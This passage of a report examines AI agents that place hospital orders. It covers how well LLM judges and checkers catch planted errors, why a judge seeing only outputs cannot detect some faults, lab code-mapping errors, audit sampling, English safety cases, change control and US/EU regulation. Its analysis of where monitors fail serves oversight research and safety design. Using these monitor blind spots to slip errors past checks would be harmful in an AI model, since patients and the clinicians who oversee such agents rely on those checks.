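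Adding more judges helped much less than adding the checker. The best single judge had a discrimination of 0.81, and all six together reached only about 0.85 because they tended to make the same mistakes. MedGemma, a medically trained version of Gemma 3, scored lower than the general model. It also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, all of which the other judges flagged.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a hospital than in this test, where most runs were faulty. If an agent carried out 10,000 tasks and made an error in 1% of them, the strongest judge would catch about 85 of the 100 errors but also flag about 255 correct runs, so only 25% of its warnings would be real. If errors occurred in 5% of tasks, 63% would be real. The 97% figure doesn't show how many false alarms the combination would raise, because the only correct runs Ghafouri selected were ones the checker had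 already passed.

### Errors that a checker cannot see

The failure of the answer-only judges follows from a formal argument that Ghafouri adopted from Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*. A judge bases its verdict on its input. If a faulty run and its correct original give the judge exactly the same input, it is equally likely to flag either one, and the expected discrimination is zero:

```
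P(flag | faulty run) − P(flag | correct run) = 0
```

Mohammadi demonstrated this with a simulated customer-support agent. In one type of error, the agent issued a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible, but sent the same reply as in the correct run. A model judge given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the errors that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type. However, it gave the same verdict on the correct original in all 151 pairs that Mohammadi could compare, so its flags in those pairs did not distinguish errors from correct runs. When the same model was given every step and instructed to check each one, it flagged all of these errors and none of 100 correct runs.

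The argument holds for any judge, however capable, because its input lacks the necessary information. It applies equally to a rule-based checker and to a person who sees only that input.

Ghafouri planted errors in the agents' actions and left the patient records unchanged, whereas a mapping error is in the record before the agent starts. For example, the EHRs at two hospitals could return the same potassium result of 3.0 under code 2823-3, one from blood and the other from dialysis fluid that was mapped to the wrong code. If everything else in the two responses is also the same, a judge has no basis for flagging only the order at the second hospital. Seeing the EHR's responses helped a lot in Ghafouri's test, but it would not reveal a mapping error like this one because the responses themselves are wrong.

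Another entry in the record will often differ, such as the earlier result of 5.8 in the invented dialysis case, but many mapping errors cause no such discrepancy.

The judges' perfect score on wrong codes may not carry over to a poorly documented hospital. In MedAgentBench, a judge can probably spot a wrong code by comparing it with the codes in the instructions. In a poorly documented hospital, the judge would have the same missing or mistaken list of codes as the agent.

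Mohammadi's argument does not cover judges that can use tools or look up more information. A judge with access to the laboratory's system could check which sample the result came from, and one with access to the mapping table could see whether anybody had confirmed the code. The hospital can also create new information by sending a specimen with a known potassium level through the laboratory and checking which code and unit arrive in the EHR.

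### How many orders to review

Staff who have this outside information can review a random sample of an agent's orders. Suppose that 0.5% of the orders rest on a miscoded test. The chance that a random order does not is 0.995, so the chance of finding at least one affected order in a sample of 100 is:

```
1 − 0.995^100 = 1 − 0.61 = 0.39
```

A review of 100 orders would therefore miss the problem more often than not.

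| Orders reviewed | Chance of including an affected order |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 300 | 78% |
| 600 | 95% |

If the reviewers find no errors in 100 orders, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3%. At a hospital where agents place 1,000 orders a day, that could mean nearly 30 orders with errors daily.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every miscoded test in the sample. If they recognise only half, they need to review about 1,200 orders for a 95% chance of finding one. If they see just the name and value on the EHR screen, they may recognise none, however many orders they review.

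A hospital can find mapping errors with less work by sampling tests instead of orders, because tracing one result per local code back to the laboratory is normally enough to check the mapping. If an agent's orders draw on 300 local tests, the hospital can check every mapping with 300 reviews. The random sample needs twice as many for a 95% chance of including at least one affected order. The hospital would still need to sample orders at random to find mistakes that the agent makes only occasionally.

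## Safety cases, change control and regulation

By tracing every laboratory test back to its source, a hospital learns which mappings it can trust on the day of the check. Somebody then has to decide whether an agent that relies on those mappings is safe enough to use, and repeat the check when the codes or the software change. England has national standards for making and recording such decisions. The US and the EU depend more on medical device law, which covers only some agents.

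### England's clinical safety standards

DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it, such as hospitals and GP practices. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards first appeared in 2009 and the current versions date from 2018. Both require a clinical safety case, which is a documented argument, with a list of hazards, that a system is safe enough for its stated use. The work has six steps:

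1. The organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, who approves the safety documents.
2. The officer's team describes what the system is for and decides in advance how much risk it will accept.
3. The team works out how the system could harm a patient and enters each possibility in a hazard log.
4. It scores each hazard by severity and likelihood.
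5. It adds controls where the score is too high, checks that they work, and scores the hazard again.
6. It writes a safety case report arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and revises the log and the report when the system changes or an incident reveals a new hazard.

The manufacturer assesses the safety of the product in general, and the hospital then assesses it in its own setting. The hospital's assessment matters more than usual for an agent, because the manufacturer can't know what each hospital's local codes mean. Suppliers that want NHS England's approval must also submit their plan, report and hazard log for review. NHS England's clinical safety group then issues a "Clinical Authority to Release", as its *Clinical Safety* explains.

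### A sample hazard entry

The NHS's example scoring matrix has five levels of severity and five of likelihood, and combines them into a score from 1 to 5. A hazard that could kill one patient counts as "major". Its score then depends on the likelihood:

| Likelihood | Score for a "major" hazard | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5 | Unacceptable |
| High | 4 | The team must reduce the risk |
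| Medium or low | 3 | Acceptable only if further reduction is impractical |
| Very low | 2 | Acceptable if further reduction is impractical or costs more than it is worth |

An entry for the invented dialysis case might read:

```
Hazard:             Agent treats a dialysis-fluid potassium as a blood potassium
Cause:              Local code K-DF has the wrong mapping (2823-3, serum or plasma)
Effect:             Agent prepares potassium for a patient who already has too much
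Possible harm:      Dangerous heart rhythm, death
Existing controls:  Agent can only pend orders; a doctor signs; a pharmacist reviews
Initial risk:       major, medium likelihood: 3
New controls:       Laboratory confirms the specimen behind every potassium code
                    Order screen shows local code, specimen and previous result
                    Software holds the order if the specimen is unconfirmed
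Remaining risk:     major, very low likelihood: 2
Review after:       any change to laboratory codes, model, prompt or EHR
```

The controls make an overdose less likely but no less dangerous, so the severity stays the same. The team has to judge how much less likely, since nobody has counted such events. The third control is the most dependable because it doesn't require anyone to notice anything.

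Even the initial score depends on how the team reads the form. *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6*, by Safehand, a consultancy that trains people in these standards, reports widespread confusion over the columns "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls". If two hospitals face the same danger, one team might count the pharmacist's review when it sets the initial likelihood and arrive at a score of 3, while the other might leave the review out at that stage, set the likelihood at "high" and arrive at 4.

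A hazard log is also limited to hazards that somebody has thought of. A team of doctors and software engineers may not know that the laboratory tests dialysis fluid. The team can still write a general entry for wrong mappings, but it needs laboratory staff to identify which codes are likely to be mapped wrongly.

### Legal force and evidence of effect

According to the 2026 review, health and care organisations currently have to "have regard to" the clinical risk management standards, which is weaker than having to comply. NHS England's guide for buyers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, is less exact and calls compliance "legally required". Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 let NHS England make future versions of the standards binding, including on IT suppliers.

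Those versions have not yet been published. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England had already held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep the standards mandatory and identified gaps, including AI and interactions between complex systems. They also considered the current ways of enforcing compliance insufficient. NHS England accepts that the standards do not adequately address AI or frequently updated software.

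NHS England credits the standards with helping to identify and reduce clinical risks, and thousands of clinical safety officers have trained under them. But NHS England gives no figures on harm prevented, so its claim rests on experience and plausibility. The QRISK2 mapping errors began in the year the standards appeared and lasted until 2016. They show that a wrong mapping can persist despite the standards, though one case can't show how many other errors the standards prevented.

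### Controlling changes to a live system

The last line of the hazard entry calls for a review after any change. Change control is the set of rules for altering a system that people already depend on. Changes are usually tried first in a test system, a copy of the EHR with invented patients, where an agent can place orders that no pharmacy will fill. The copy needs the same code tables as the live system, or the agent may pass its tests using codes that the hospital no longer uses.

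After each change, staff run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what used to work still does. Such a test could easily have missed the fault in Brigham's thyroid reminder, which still looked for an old amiodarone code. A stored test patient who had been on the drug for years would also have had the old code, so the reminder would have appeared. To find the fault, testers would have had to place a new amiodarone order through the live drug list, with a start date more than a year in the past.

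A test must also follow the data to its final destination, which the VA's test plan did not do. Tests with deliberately dangerous input are just as important. Prictor, in the legal analysis mentioned earlier, cites a large Korean hospital that installed software to block overdoses of high-risk drugs. A programming error still let through nine orders above the maximum dose, and the hospital found no more such orders after correcting it.

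Once a change has passed its tests, the hospital can release it in stages. An agent might first run in shadow mode, preparing orders that reviewers see but doctors and nurses do not. It could then pend orders on one ward and later on others. If a wrong mapping affects one order in 200, the error will occur about once every ten days on a ward with 20 agent orders a day, so a two-day trial would probably miss it.

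The hospital also needs to be able to switch the function off, as TPP did with QRISK2 while it repaired the calculator, without waiting for the vendor. This requires a contract that allows it, a technical switch, and staff who still know how to do the work themselves. If an agent has cancelled one blood thinner but not yet ordered its replacement, it should not be stopped unless somebody receives a list of what it left undone.

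### Why agents strain change control

Conventional software changes when its maker releases a new version. An agent's behaviour can change for at least three reasons: the language model's developer updates the model, the vendor edits the prompt (the standing instructions to the model), or the hospital alters its codes. Often three different organisations make these changes without having to consult each other.

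Suppose the model changes four times a year, the prompt once a month and the hospital's code tables once a week. That adds up to 68 changes a year, so a safety case that describes one exact combination would be out of date within days. If the hospital has 200 test tasks and runs each five times after every change, it needs 68,000 runs a year. Computers can do these runs, but a person has to investigate the failures.

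Five runs per task may not be enough. If an update lowered an agent's success rate on a task from 98% to 90%, the agent would still pass all five runs 59% of the time, so the hospital would probably miss the decline. With 29 runs, the chance of at least one failure rises to 95%. But the old version, at 98%, would also fail at least once in 29 runs about 44% of the time. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of a decline, and the hospital has to compare failure rates over many runs, which it doesn't have to do for ordinary decision support rules.

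Some model updates arrive without notice. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises manufacturers to negotiate advance notice of changes and "version pinning", which keeps a product on one version of the model. The firm has also proposed repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced updates. It sells such services, but the advice is sound for hospitals too. However, pinning keeps only the model constant. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that performance can drift without any discrete change to the product, while US quality rules for devices call for new verification when the design changes. For example, a laboratory can start using a new code without any change to the agent's design.

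Maintaining mappings and rules was hard even before AI agents. In a US case report quoted by Prictor, Stone calls it "a daunting task" to follow every change in outside systems and test before each upgrade. A hospital could reduce this work by sorting changes according to the tests they need. A new code for a canteen allergy label might need no clinical tests, while a new potassium code should trigger every test that involves potassium. To do this, the hospital needs a list of the codes each agent function uses. If its systems are poorly documented, it would have to compile that list first.

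### Checklists and guidance for US hospitals

US hospitals have no direct equivalent of the English safety case. The closest thing is the SAFER Guides, checklists from the federal health IT office (ONC), which revised them in 2025. Hospital teams use them to rate their own EHR practices, including how they test changes and maintain decision support, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". For the 2026 reporting year, hospitals in Medicare's EHR programme must confirm that they have completed the self-assessment. They don't have to reach any particular score, so the confirmation isn't evidence that their patients are safer.

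The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It advises hospitals to set up governance for AI tools, check them locally, monitor them in use, train staff and report safety events confidentially. Local checks are the most relevant to poor documentation because they could expose a wrong mapping that a vendor's tests would miss. There is no good evidence yet that hospitals that follow the guidance have fewer AI errors.

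### When an agent counts as a medical device in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains that decision support software does not count as a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and it must support or give recommendations to a health professional. That professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently and not rely mainly on the software.

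None of the examples in the guidance is an agent that places orders, so the last two rows of this table are inferences from the four conditions.

| What the software does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Not a device |
| Suggests several intravenous fluids from a daily blood panel | Not a device |
| Detects possible sepsis and raises an alarm | Device |
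| Pends one specific potassium order | Unclear; the FDA would not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold |
| Signs the potassium order itself | Probably a device, because it acts in place of the clinician |

Software can also count as a medical device because it is used under time pressure. The FDA reasons that people in a hurry rely too much on automated advice (automation bias) and can't properly review its basis. Device law may therefore cover an agent that treats a potassium emergency but not one that suggests routine potassium replacement.

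The guidance recommends that software alert the clinician to missing, corrupted or unexpected input. This would help with a result that has lost its unit, but less with the dialysis result of 3.0, which is present, well formed and plausible. The recommendation to state which inputs the software needs, and of what quality, would be more useful in that case, because a vendor could use that statement to require a confirmed specimen. However, the guidance is not binding, and the recommendation applies to software whose maker wants to stay outside device law.

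### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. The FDA's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on 19 October. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington expects that formal guidance may take months or years, as it did after a similar paper on AI in 2019.

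The paper proposes rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In two of its examples, reported by Innolitics, an AI acting alone would rank lower if it prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat than if it started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Review would then resemble a doctor's training, with standard tests first, then supervised use, then continued checks. The proposed tests include unit conversions, implausible values, repeated runs, recognising tool errors, and stopping for a person before an irreversible action. Agents had trouble with several of these in the studies described earlier.

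The FDA wants to evaluate the finished product as its maker intends hospitals to use it, not the language model alone. This is sensible, but it leaves open how well a maker's test predicts performance in a hospital with its own codes. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring in real hospitals could find mapping errors that no test before approval would contain, though only after the agent has begun to rely on the faulty mappings. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this trade before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it.

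Covington reports that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents but asks whether they need additional evaluation and oversight. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect updates to a model supplied by another company. One idea is a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer would describe the model to the FDA. According to Innolitics, the agency envisions that the file would include commitments to announce updates.

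The FDA's existing process can already clear limited products. In December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, which Innolitics describes as a language model that handles the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions. This design narrows where the model can make mistakes, but the protocol would still go wrong if it received a result under the wrong code.

This system was designed around commercial products, so it poorly fits hospitals that build their own agents. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate legal framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that three experts supported the plan.

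### US certification of record systems

Federal certification covers the EHR rather than the agent, but it has also included requirements for AI inside the EHR. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the tool's purpose, known risks, training data, performance and maintenance among them. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

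The HTI-5 rule of October 2026 removes both requirements. When ONC proposed the change, it argued that the information, often called a model card, had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. That is a fair objection to model cards but a weaker reason to drop risk management, which can protect patients even if no doctor reads about it.

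ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) mostly takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The old requirements therefore still apply in early December. Removing them will have little effect on mapping errors, because a model card describes the model and its training data, not the codes used by the hospital that installs it. But hospitals that want model card information for a safety review will have to ask for it in their contracts.

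### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

In the EU, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment decisions. Its risk class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do, and every class except the lowest needs approval from an independent assessor. An agent that doses potassium would almost certainly need that approval. UK law also treats some clinical software as a device, so an agent in an English hospital may have to satisfy device law as well as the two safety standards.

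The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in devices that need independent assessment. Manufacturers must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, and hospitals must assign competent people to oversee the system. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

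As in the US, whether device law applies depends largely on what the vendor says the product is for. A vendor that sells an agent as an administrative assistant may stay outside device law, even if doctors come to use its summaries to choose doses. A hospital can't define the product's purpose for the vendor, but it can restrict the agent to the stated use.

### Who is responsible for the harm

Prictor tests Australian law on a hypothetical death caused by a software error that closely resembles a value set error. A drug database has separate categories for alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs that do both. A programmer wrongly assumes that the beta-blocker list includes the combined drugs, so the software recommends a beta-blocker for a heart patient who already takes a combined drug. The doctor prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose.

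| Claim | Prictor's assessment |
|---|---|
| Patient's estate against the clinician | Likely to succeed, since reliance on faulty software is a weak defence |
| Patient's estate against the developer, for negligence | Less likely, because a clinician stands between the software and the patient |
| Patient's estate against the developer, under consumer law | Possible, if the estate can show that the defect caused the death |
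| Clinician against the developer | Better under contract or consumer law than for negligence, but compensation may be small |

Clinicians are the most exposed to liability because decision support software only gives advice, which the law expects a professional to check. Prictor recognises that this is becoming unfair, since hospitals buy such software for clinicians to rely on. In October 2026, US provider groups asked the FDA to make developers responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They are right about the model, which doctors cannot test while seeing patients, but a developer is less well placed to know that a ward's potassium code covers dialysis fluid.

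Legal responsibility may shift toward developers as software gains authority. Prictor expects a developer's duty of care to become clearer the more a product invites reliance, and cites the view that the manufacturer alone would be liable if a machine both made and carried out clinical decisions. Agents that sign their own orders come close to meeting that condition. Vendors therefore have a legal as well as a medical reason to keep a clinician's signature on every order, even when the clinician is unlikely to spot an error.

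Prictor leaves out the hospital's liability, though she calls it important in practice. That liability may be the central question for agents on poorly documented systems, because the hospital often owns the mapping table, decides what the agent may do, and knows or could find out which codes nobody has confirmed. If K-DF is mapped wrongly, the vendor can argue that its agent correctly read what the hospital gave it. The hospital might reply that the vendor should have made the agent check the specimen.

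A hospital that wants an agent to refuse results with an unconfirmed specimen should write that requirement into the purchase contract. In *Goldiwood v ADL*, an Australian case that Prictor discusses, software with three defects was still of acceptable quality, because some faults in software are inevitable. But it was unfit for its purpose where it lacked functions that the buyer had said it needed.
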